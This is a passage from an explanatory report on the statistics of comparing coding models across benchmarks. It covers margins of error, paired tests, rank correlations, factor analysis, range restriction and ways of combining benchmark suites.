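| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | ±3.3 | ±1.4 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | ±3.7 | ±1.4 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | ±3.5 | ±1.2 | 4 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the margins for reruns would conclude that Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra, since 67.3 ± 1.9 and 63.7 ± 1.5 don't overlap. That conclusion would hold for these 100 tasks at most. For a claim about tasks of this kind in general, the choice of tasks matters too. With partial credit there are no simple passes to count, but the comparison can still use the fact that both models took the same tasks. If the two scores have margins a and b, and the models' scores on individual tasks have a correlation of r,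 the margin of the difference is

√(a² + b² − 2rab)

For these two models, r is 0.42, so the margin is √(4.7² + 5.5² − 2 × 0.42 × 4.7 × 5.5), or about 5.5 points. Without the last term, which accounts for both models attempting the same tasks, the margin would be 7.2 points. The lead of 3.6 points is smaller than either margin. Vrdoljak and colleagues resampled the tasks instead of using a formula, and got an interval from −1.4 to +9.7 points and a p-value of 0.20. Opus 5.5 scored higher on 53 tasks and Astra on 41.

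Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash by 6.5 points, even though their separate intervals overlap (42.8 to 50.2 and 35.7 to 44.3). Many readers would mistake that overlap for a tie. The gap would exceed its margin of error, 5.7 points, even if the two models had taken different tasks. The paired interval is narrower, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and also excludes zero. Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 remain tied under the paired test.

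More runs would not do much to separate the two leaders. For n tasks with k runs each, the margin of a score is

1.96 × √((T² + R²/k) / n)

where T is the standard deviation of the model's true scores across tasks and R is the standard deviation between its runs on one task. For Opus 5.5, T is about 23 points and R about 14. One run per task would have given a margin of 5.3 points. Five runs bring it down to 4.7, and no number of further runs could bring it below 4.5. If Toptal had spent the same 500 attempts on 500 different tasks, the margin would have been 2.4. But a new task takes an engineer's time to write, while a rerun needs only computing, which is why benchmarks so often have few tasks and many runs.

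Running each task several times shows differences between models that an average score hides and a single run can't reveal. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36, so Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who can make several attempts and recognise a good one. Astra earned full credit on every run for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5.

The rules for excluding runs can also affect results. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that reached the limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times with Opus 5.5 and never with Astra. A user whose agent runs out of steps may well have nothing usable. If each of those 27 runs had replaced an average run and scored zero, Opus 5.5 would have lost about 3.6 points, its entire lead. This is a rough upper estimate, because an unfinished attempt can still earn partial credit. Dan and colleagues instead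 graded whatever code existed when time ran out. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the time limit in 78 attempts and passed 65 of them.

The choice of tasks may have had the opposite effect. Task writers tested their tasks on Claude Opus 5, and Toptal selected the final 100 for being difficult for leading models. If Opus 5's failures strongly influenced that selection, the benchmark could be unusually hard for Anthropic's later models, which probably share some of Opus 5's weaknesses.

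### Guidelines, and what it costs to follow them

Baltes and colleagues wrote their guidelines because few published results can be repeated. They cite a review of 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI's models and supplied their code or data. Only five of those 18 supplied enough for the reviewers to run anything, and the reviewers couldn't fully reproduce the results of any of the five.

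The guidelines require researchers to report the exact version of a model, the settings they chose, the date of the study and all prompts. Knowing the version and date would have helped to explain the 6.5-point gap between the two GPT-4o results. Tokumasu and colleagues left Copilot out of most of their analysis because it doesn't show which model it uses. Prompts matter because formatting alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 points in work by Sclar and colleagues, which the guidelines cite. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so giving every model the same prompt is not necessarily fair.

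The guidelines also recommend including an open model as a baseline. An earlier version, *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (2024), points out that companies do not promise to keep old versions of commercial models available. Anyone who has saved an open model's weights can rerun a study years later, though Baltes and colleagues note that the outputs may not be identical. To account for chance, they ask for inferential statistics where these apply. Three to five runs per task are common in the studies discussed here, and Rudyk and colleagues say that ten would have given them firmer results.

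Testing several models in several harnesses, with repeated runs, takes a lot of computing time and money. Khojah and colleagues used about 2,800 hours of GPU time to run their self-hosted models on short functions. For agents, Badertdinov and colleagues report that one pass of DeepSeek-V3 through the 294 tasks of the first SWE-rebench took about seven hours on 16 GPUs, so their five runs used about 560 GPU hours for a single model. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, an attempt with a leading commercial model cost between $2.30 and $3. At that price, running seven models in three harnesses five times each would mean 105 passes through 642 tasks and cost roughly $155,000 to $200,000, which few university groups could pay for one paper.

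Teams rarely need to test every combination of model and harness, because a narrower claim needs less evidence. A team choosing a model for its own harness can test in that harness alone, and a company that uses only one model can ignore the others.

Researchers who recommend a technique for models in general need to test several models, and they can offset the cost by running each one fewer times. In the AtCoder results, the effect of switching to Japanese had a standard deviation of 8 points across models. Rerunning one model 15 times would not reduce the uncertainty from that variation. Running five models three times each would cost about the same if the models were similarly priced, and would reduce the standard error of the average effect to about 3.6 points. Using small open models would cost even less, but their results can be misleading. The three small models in that study all did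 worse in Japanese, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly changed and o3-mini improved.

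## The same models on several benchmarks: where rankings agree and where they reverse

People who use benchmarks to choose a model care more about the order of the models than about their scores. Two benchmarks can give very different scores and still lead to the same choice if they put the models in the same order.

Kendall's rank correlation measures how far two orders agree by comparing the models two at a time. A pair agrees if the same model is ahead on both benchmarks, and disagrees if a different model is ahead on each. A tie counts as neither. The correlation is

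τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree.

The Darmstadt study, in which six models attempted tasks from four function-level benchmarks, is small enough to check by hand. Sharifloo and colleagues report these numbers of failed tasks:

| Model | HumanEval (164 tasks) | LiveCodeBench (175) | BigCodeBench-Hard (148) | MBPP (378) |
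|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 54 | 109 | 11 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7 | 73 | 102 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 76 | 107 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 85 | 107 | 14 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 28 | 110 | 114 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 100 | 101 | 32 |

Six models form 15 pairs. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench rank 14 of them in the same order and reverse only Mistral and Llama, so Kendall's τ is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. Two unrelated rankings would agree this closely less than 1% of the time.

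HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard rank six of the 15 pairs of models in the same order and eight in the opposite order. The remaining pair, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, ties on BigCodeBench-Hard, so Kendall's τ is (6 − 8)/15, or −0.13. From HumanEval to BigCodeBench-Hard, Llama rises from last place to first and Claude Sonnet 4 falls from first to fifth.

The same calculation for every pair of benchmarks gives:

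| | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.67 | 0.87 | −0.13 |
| MBPP | | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| LiveCodeBench | | | 0.00 |

Three of the benchmarks rank the models in a fairly similar order, but BigCodeBench-Hard's ranking doesn't match any of theirs. Someone who tested these models only on BigCodeBench-Hard would have chosen Llama, which failed the most tasks on HumanEval and MBPP.

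### Is Llama's first place real?

The six models' failures on BigCodeBench-Hard range from 101 to 114. One standard error for a single model is about 5.5 tasks, so the order could easily be due to chance and is not evidence against another benchmark's ranking. Cochran's Q, a test for comparing several models on the same tasks, estimates how often six equally good models would differ by at least as much as observed. For the study's counts, the result is about 13% on BigCodeBench-Hard and less than one in a million on each of the other three benchmarks.

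Comparing Llama and Claude Sonnet 4 directly leads to the same conclusion. The counts imply that there were at least 18 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks that only one of them solved. In the case most favourable to Llama, it solved 13 of those and Claude solved five. In 18 coin tosses, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, happens about 10% of the time.

On 15 of the tasks, only one of the six models succeeded, and on eight of those it was Llama. If all six had been equally likely to be the only one to succeed, the chance of any model reaching eight would have been less than 1%. So Llama probably solves different tasks from the others, even though its total is not reliably better.

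Sharifloo and colleagues found that when Llama solved tasks that other models failed, it had often taken the prompt literally. In task 147, the program has to go through the addresses in a network. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped the network and broadcast addresses, as Python programmers usually do. Llama included every address, as the prompt asked, and passed.

This explanation fits the vague instructions and strict tests described earlier, but the researchers formed it after seeing which tasks Llama had solved, and they don't say how many of the tasks it fits. They could test it by adding the missing detail to each prompt. If literal reading is the cause, Claude should then catch up. Literal reading may suit some users, but many would want the conventional behaviour without having to ask for it.

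### FrontierCode, where models have to infer what is wanted

FrontierCode tests for almost the opposite habit. Its prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the model is expected to work out the rest from the codebase. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released the benchmark in June 2026. According to Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each.

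The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria. Some are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a solution that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. A solution that passes every blocker but misses style criteria worth 15% of the weight scores 85%.

Several checks go beyond ordinary tests. One requires the model's own tests to fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem. Others limit which files a patch may change, and a language model reviews qualities such as readability. A language model can also adapt the hidden tests to the names a solution uses, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation` in Pylint.

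One task shows how strict the maintainers can be. It asks the model to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints to the standard error stream, and to use it for every warning in the codebase. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the same stream. The output is identical, so a test of it would not catch the difference. The patch still fails a blocker, because if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, the first line of these warnings would be separated from the rest.

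Cognition runs each model five times at each of its reasoning-effort levels and reports the score from the best level. This slightly favours models with more levels, since the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. The models also don't all use the same harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among those used.

Even within the first version of FrontierCode, the gap between two models depended heavily on which tasks were counted. Lu and colleagues give scores for the 50 hardest tasks, the 100 hardest and all 150. If each model's best effort level was the same throughout, subtraction gives its score on each group of 50:

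| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hardest | 13.4% | 3.8% | 10 |
| Next 50 | about 55% | about 28% | 27 |
| 50 easiest | about 87% | about 79% | 8 |

The same one of the two models leads each time, by 8, 27 and 10 points. Item response theory predicts this pattern for tasks that are too easy, well matched and too hard for the models, respectively.

### The same eight models on two versions

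In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced the tasks. The new tasks come from 55% more codebases, include security fixes and performance work, and have 43% more blockers. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines. More of the criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Rank | Version 2.0 | Rank |
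|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 |

The gap between first and last place grew from 11 points to 28, probably not just because the new tasks are harder. On the ability scale used earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 are about 0.4 units apart on version 1.1 and 1.4 on version 2.0. That scale was built for tasks scored pass or fail, so it fits these scores only loosely, but a threefold difference is hard to attribute to the loose fit. The new tasks seem to depend more on something the two leaders do better, and thoroughness is an obvious candidate.

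The order changed less than the scores. Of the 28 pairs of models, 24 kept the same order and four reversed, so τ is 0.71. In three of the reversals, SWE-2 fell behind Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder. In the fourth, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash swapped the last two places.

All four reversals could be noise. The models that changed places were at most 3.0 points apart on version 1.1 and 4.7 on version 2.0. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, which has 100 tasks and five runs of each, a single score has a margin of error of three to six points, and FrontierCode's margins are probably similar.

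SWE-2 still lost more than the three models that overtook it, dropping 26 points while they dropped between 19 and 23. SWE-2 appears to be Cognition's own model. A company that tests its model on its own benchmark throughout development may unintentionally fit the model to that benchmark, and the advantage would shrink when the tasks changed. Cognition gives no sign that this happened, and SWE-2 would show the same drop if it were simply less thorough.

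### Other benchmarks from late 2026

Several of these models also have scores on other recent benchmarks. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores below are from Vals AI, which ran every model in the Terminus 2 harness. The Real-SWE scores are from Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026).

| Model | ExpertCrowd-SWE | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 45.5% | 87.6% | – |
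| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 42.8% | 87.3% | 33.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | – | 85.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | – | 81.3% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 19.3% | – | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | – | – | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 17.7% | – | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 85.8% | 16.2% |

The four models tested on both ExpertCrowd-SWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 ranked in the same order on each, although their scores span 27 points on one and 6 on the other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra on both of those benchmarks and on both versions of FrontierCode, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. None of these leads means much on its own. If the two models were equally good, one of them would still lead on all four about one time in eight, so the consistent lead is only weak evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 is better.

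The rankings differ most for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that it ranks third, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, on version 1.1 of DeepSWE, Datacurve's set of 113 original tasks. It trails Opus 5.5 by 11 points on FrontierCode 1.1, 26 on FrontierCode 2.0 and 35 on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

Partial credit on ExpertCrowd-SWE doesn't explain this. DeepSWE grades solutions as pass or fail, but DeepSeek would be far behind on ExpertCrowd-SWE under that rule too. It earned full credit in only 3.0% of its runs there, compared with 26.6% for Opus 5.5. Lower in the ranking, pass-or-fail grading would move Qwen 3.8 Max below DeepSeek. Qwen is one point ahead with partial credit, but it earned full credit in only 1.0% of its runs.

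The remaining possible explanations are the tasks, the harness and the training. DeepSWE's single command-line tool may suit DeepSeek, and training on similar tasks would also raise its score there. Vrdoljak and colleagues call their comparison indicative rather than controlled, which seems right. But DeepSeek was far behind on two other benchmarks, made by different companies, so a buyer who had seen only DeepSWE would probably have overrated it.

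### Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra change places

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 17 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE but trails it by 5 on Real-SWE. Real-SWE's tasks come from private codebases that Specific Labs licensed from companies. In one, the model has to fix an invoicing service so that each business on it charges the right tax, which means working with an outside tax provider and handling exempt customers. The comparison is too weak to show that Fable is better at such work.

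Real-SWE has only ten tasks, with eight runs of each. Fable succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs and Astra in 27, a gap of 5 points. Even if all 80 runs were independent, the standard error of that gap would be 7.6 points. The runs aren't independent, because a model that solves a task once tends to solve it again. If a model's success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the formula given earlier for tasks and reruns gives a single score a 95% margin of about 20 points, and running each task a hundred times would hardly reduce it.

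The benchmarks' set-ups also differ. On Real-SWE, Fable worked in Claude Code and Astra in Codex CLI, their makers' own products. ExpertCrowd-SWE ran both models on one platform that used neither product. Specific Labs says that it compares combinations of model and harness, so its ranking could be correct and still be weak evidence of how the models compare on their own.

GPT-5.6 Sol changes rank more than either of them. It is slightly ahead of Fable on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but last on Real-SWE, where it succeeded in 13 runs and Fable in 31. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, though it comes from only ten tasks. The two benchmarks also test very different work, with command-line puzzles in one and code such as a company's billing system in the other.

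Real-SWE also places GLM 5.3 ten points ahead of Kimi K3, at 28.8% and 18.8%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares a new model called Beam with several others, has Kimi K3 ahead on two other benchmarks:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks | SWE Atlas Codebase QnA |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 88.2% | 68.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.3% | 61.0% |
| Beam | 76.5% | 31.8% |

SWE Atlas Codebase QnA tests how well a model answers technical questions about a codebase by reading and running the code. The two benchmarks rank these three models in the same order, so the rank correlation τ is 1. But Beam is 12 points behind Kimi K3 at changing code and 36 points behind at explaining it. τ doesn't measure the size of these gaps, which would matter more than the order to someone who wanted help understanding an unfamiliar codebase.

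### The case for a single general ability

The reversals so far involve a handful of models each. Studies of many models at once usually find that the benchmarks largely agree.

Most of these studies use factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The method looks for hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between scores. With a single factor F, a model's standardised score on benchmark i is

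score on i = λᵢF + the rest

where λᵢ is the benchmark's loading and "the rest" is specific to that benchmark. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied this method to 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor was enough, and it explained 75% of the variation. Three of the benchmarks test coding, and their loadings on this factor are 0.926 for LiveCodeBench, 0.922 for SciCode (programming problems from scientific research) and 0.834 for Terminal-Bench.

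These loadings imply correlations of 0.85 between LiveCodeBench and SciCode and 0.77 between LiveCodeBench and Terminal-Bench. These correlations are high enough to support the common practice of judging a model by one coding benchmark, at least when the models differ as much as these 156 do.

The same numbers are weak evidence that the benchmarks measure coding in particular. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a loading of 0.943, so its implied correlation with LiveCodeBench is 0.87. That is higher than LiveCodeBench's correlation with either of the other coding benchmarks, so these scores lack discriminant validity. The real correlations may differ a little from the implied ones, but across models of very different strength, a coding score seems to reflect mainly a model's general capability.

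*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes two earlier studies that also found positive correlations between models' scores on different tasks. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 for 29 models and needed three factors to explain the scores. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports the strongest general factor, which explains 90% of the variation across five benchmarks for 19 models. Only one of the five, HumanEval, tests coding. Krakauer points out that later models tend to be better at everything, which raises every correlation even if the benchmarks have nothing else in common.

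Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, and unrelated random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a largest component of about 60%. The 64% is therefore almost no evidence of how strong the general factor is now. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

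The number of factors also depends on the benchmarks and on the rule for when to stop adding factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. None of the eight is coding, so the study is no evidence for or against a separate coding ability. But it does show that a broader set of tasks can show differences missed by an average. Two models had nearly equal ratings from human users (1322 and 1316) but clearly different profiles across the eight factors.

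### How many things a coding benchmark measures

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, looked inside individual benchmarks, including several that contain only coding tasks. They start with a table of which models passed which tasks and split the variation in it into independent components. If component i accounts for a share sᵢ of the variation, the number of independent signals is

effective dimensionality = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

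If one component accounts for everything, the result is 1. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 1/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5, because the two small components add little.

| Coding benchmark | Models or agents | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 125 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 13 | 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 84 | 3.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 52 | 6.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 134 | 7.9 |
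| BigCodeBench | 153 | 28.9 |

The EvalPlus analysis is the closest thing here to a factor analysis of coding benchmarks alone. It uses four scores per model, from HumanEval, MBPP and a stricter version of each, and the first component accounts for 91% of the variation. The scores agree strongly, but much of that agreement was guaranteed because each stricter version has largely the same tasks as the original. With only four scores, the analysis also could not have found more than four components.

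Sha and Zhao treat the larger figures as upper limits, because luck in passing or failing single tasks looks like extra dimensions. For BigCodeBench, only about eight components were larger than random data would produce, and only two or three appeared reliably when the researchers split the set of models in half. Three components were enough to reproduce the ranking of the models almost exactly.

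In 93% of BigCodeBench's task pairs, passing one task is at most weakly correlated with passing the other, compared with 57% on SWE-bench Verified. Sha and Zhao take this as a sign of breadth. Some of the weak correlation could equally come from tasks that no model can pass reliably because the instructions are vague and the tests strict. The Darmstadt researchers found such tasks in the hard subset, which would also help explain why BigCodeBench-Hard ranked their six models so differently.

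Variety of subject matter had very little effect. A sample of 100 BigCodeBench tasks that all use pandas, a data-analysis library, had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with about 19 for a sample spread over seven libraries. Benchmark designers who add more libraries may therefore learn less than they expect about differences between models, though they would still learn whether a model can use those libraries.

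On SWE-bench Verified, the largest component is nearly identical to the total score, with a correlation of 0.999. The second separates pre-2025 agents from later ones, which Sha and Zhao attribute to changes in how agents search a codebase. A difference between Django and Sphinx tasks appears only in the fourth component, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Few of the 134 agents can therefore have been as lopsided as the invented model that did much better on Django than elsewhere.

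### Why strong correlations and frequent reversals can both be real

A correlation depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose scores on benchmarks A and B have a correlation of 0.9 across all models. In standardised units, a model's score on B is then 0.9 times its score on A plus a remainder with a variance of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

Now take only the leading models, and suppose their scores on A are a fifth as widely spread. The variance of A falls from 1 to 0.04, so the part of B that depends on A has a variance of 0.81 × 0.04, or 0.032. The remainder still has a variance of 0.19. A now explains only 0.032/0.222 of the variation in B, or about 15%, and the correlation is the square root of that, 0.38. In general, if the original correlation is r and the spread shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the new correlation is

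r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. The last column of the table shows each correlation as the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks would rank in the same order if scores followed a bell curve. Random ordering would give 50%.

| Spread compared with all models | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half | 0.72 | 76% |
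| Three tenths | 0.53 | 68% |
| A fifth | 0.38 | 62% |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 56% |

On Vals AI's LiveCodeBench leaderboard, 36 models score within 5.5 points of each other, while weaker ones trail the leader by more than 60 points. A single benchmark will rarely mislead someone choosing between a small open model and a leading commercial one, but its ranking of any two of those 36 predicts their order on a different benchmark little better than a guess would.

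The two versions of FrontierCode show the same effect on a small scale. Across all eight models, τ is 0.71. It falls to 0.47 without Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and to 0 among the four models ranked third to sixth. Those four are within 3 points of each other on version 1.1 and within 5 on version 2.0.

The formula assumes that the remainder is as large among leading models as among the rest. It could be smaller, for instance if the leading companies all train on similar data, and the correlation would then be higher than the formula predicts. Results from ExpertCrowd-SWE suggest that the remainder is still substantial. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly equal totals, but they differ by 40 points or more on 14 of the 100 tasks. Opus 5.5 is ahead on eight of those and Astra on six, so a modest change in the choice of tasks could put either first.

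Range restriction can shrink a correlation but can't turn a positive one negative. Sha and Zhao found a correlation that did change sign on the Open LLM Leaderboard, though none of its six benchmarks tests coding. Scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning had a correlation of about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 among 188 of the better-known ones. Some of the companies may have trained for one skill at the expense of the other. Selection alone can also produce this pattern. If people pay attention to models with high total scores, a model that is weak in one area has to be strong in another to be noticed.

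A general factor also describes how scores correlate across models as companies released them. It doesn't predict whether training a model for one benchmark will raise its other scores. The checkpoints in the Django study all gained on SWE-bench Verified, while most of their other scores fell.

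## Choosing benchmarks and combining their scores

Anyone who tests models on several benchmarks has to decide which benchmarks to include and how to choose one model from several rankings. Either decision can change which model comes first.

### Putting a suite together

Suite builders should start with the claim they want to support, because it determines which kinds of work the tasks must cover. OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, wanted to help its users choose a model. It looked at what people did on its cloud service, found five common kinds of work, and picked a benchmark for each. Usage data is a better basis than guesswork, but its data covers only OpenHands' customers and the work they already give to an agent.

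The next step is to remove benchmarks that repeat one another. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories, so a second benchmark usually adds a little more information if it comes from another category. Duplicates also give too much weight to the skill they share. In an average of HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+ and SWE-bench, four fifths of the weight goes to writing short Python functions.

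Every model should then run in the same harness, unless the claim is about combinations of model and harness. Keeping the harness the same over time is hard. OpenHands runs every model in the OpenHands harness, but the Hugging Face page with the June 2026 results lists harness versions from 1.8.3 to 1.18.1. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 71.9% with version 1.18.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.2% with version 1.11.0. Some of that 3.7-point gap may come from improvements to the harness.

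The suite also needs a margin of error. If the errors of its k benchmarks are independent, the standard error of their equally weighted average is

√(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₖ²) / k

where e₁ to eₖ are the standard errors of the separate scores. Take three benchmarks with 132, 66 and 124 tasks, and a model that solves about half of each. The separate errors are 4.4, 6.2 and 4.5 points, and the error of the average is 2.9. The 95% margin is 12 points for the 66-task benchmark alone and less than 6 for the average.

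One very small benchmark can undo much of that gain. OpenHands' published scores for Commit0, its benchmark for building software from scratch, are all multiples of one sixteenth, so Commit0 seems to have 16 tasks. For a model that solves half of them, Commit0 alone gives the five-part average a margin of error of about 5 points, which is more than the gap between the two Claude models.

### Four suites in late 2026

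Besides OpenHands, three organisations run well-known suites that include coding. Artificial Analysis publishes the Coding Agent Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks of all kinds in June 2026. Princeton University's *HAL*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covers nine benchmarks, about half of which involve programming.

| Suite | Coding benchmarks | How it combines scores |
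|---|---|---|
| OpenHands Index | SWE-bench Verified (issues), Commit0 (new software), SWE-Bench Multimodal (user interfaces), SWT-Bench (tests), GAIA (finding information) | Average, one fifth each |
| Coding Agent Index 2.1 | FrontierCode-AA 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | Average, one third each |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Several among the 41 | Fitted ability scale |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO, SciCode, CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench | Shows each score separately, with its cost |

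GAIA is an odd choice for the OpenHands coding index. Princeton University classifies it as a web assistance benchmark, so a fifth of the index's score may have little to do with code.

The suites differ most in how they deal with benchmarks that are no longer useful. Artificial Analysis replaces them quickly. Its Coding Agent Index has gone through eight versions since May 2026. The part that tests code changes has used SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE, FrontierCode 1.1 and now FrontierCode 2.0, and the command-line part has moved from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 4.1. Only SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of 124 questions about codebases, has kept its tasks, but its grading has changed several times. A score from May is therefore not comparable with one from November. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that it had held back updates to its broader Intelligence Index to keep it stable while companies released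 major models. It then dropped a saturated science benchmark anyway, because models were improving so fast.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the Intelligence Index in October, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weights model, 46. Coding makes up a quarter of the index, with 15% for FrontierCode 2.0 and 10% for Terminal-Bench 4.0. The new version has harder tasks and more private tasks. Either change could have widened the gap, and because Artificial Analysis made both at once, the total scores can't show how much each contributed.

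The OpenHands Index has changed much less. In June it still had the five benchmarks it started with, including SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had abandoned in February. Claude Opus 4.8 led, and the best model from another company was GPT-5.5, which scored 65.9%.

Princeton University has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard while it studies how reliable agents are. It has also declared one benchmark, CORE-Bench, solved. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score with Princeton's own harness, 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 77.8% in Claude Code, which rose to 95.5% after people corrected the grading by hand.

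Epoch AI has less need to retire benchmarks. A benchmark on which every new model scores 99% still helps to place older models on the fitted scale, and it hardly affects where the newest ones fall.

### Four ways to combine scores

The methods are easy to compare on the Darmstadt results because all six models attempted all 865 tasks. The table uses the failure counts that Sharifloo and colleagues published.

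| Model | Mean pass rate | Mean rank | Pairwise wins | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.8% | 2.5 | 70% | 689 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 70.7% | 1.9 | 82.5% | 674 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.3% | 2.8 | 65% | 659 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 3.9 | 42.5% | 634 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.7% | 4.5 | 30% | 600 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 59.2% | 5.5 | 10% | 590 |

The mean pass rate is the average of a model's four scores. Claude passed 98.8% of HumanEval, 97.1% of MBPP, 69.1% of LiveCodeBench and 26.4% of BigCodeBench-Hard, for a mean of 72.8%. Each benchmark makes up a quarter of the mean, whether it has 148 tasks or 378.

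The mean rank uses only the models' order on each benchmark. Qwen3-Coder came second on three benchmarks and tied for first on MBPP, which counts as a rank of 1.5, so its mean rank is (2 + 1.5 + 2 + 2)/4, or about 1.9. Claude came first twice, third once and fifth once, for a mean rank of 2.5. Qwen3-Coder therefore leads by mean rank, although Claude leads by mean pass rate.

Another way to combine the scores is to count pairwise wins. Each model is compared with each of the other five on every benchmark, which gives 20 comparisons per model, and a tie counts as half a win. Qwen gets 16.5 wins out of 20. When every model has taken every benchmark, counting wins always gives the same order as the mean rank, because a model's share of wins is (M − mean rank)/(M − 1), where M is the number of models.

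Leaving out one benchmark can change the leader under either method:

| Benchmark left out | Claude, mean pass rate | Qwen, mean pass rate | Claude, mean rank | Qwen, mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **72.8%** | 70.7% | 2.5 | **1.9** |
| HumanEval | **64.2%** | 62.3% | 3.0 | **1.8** |
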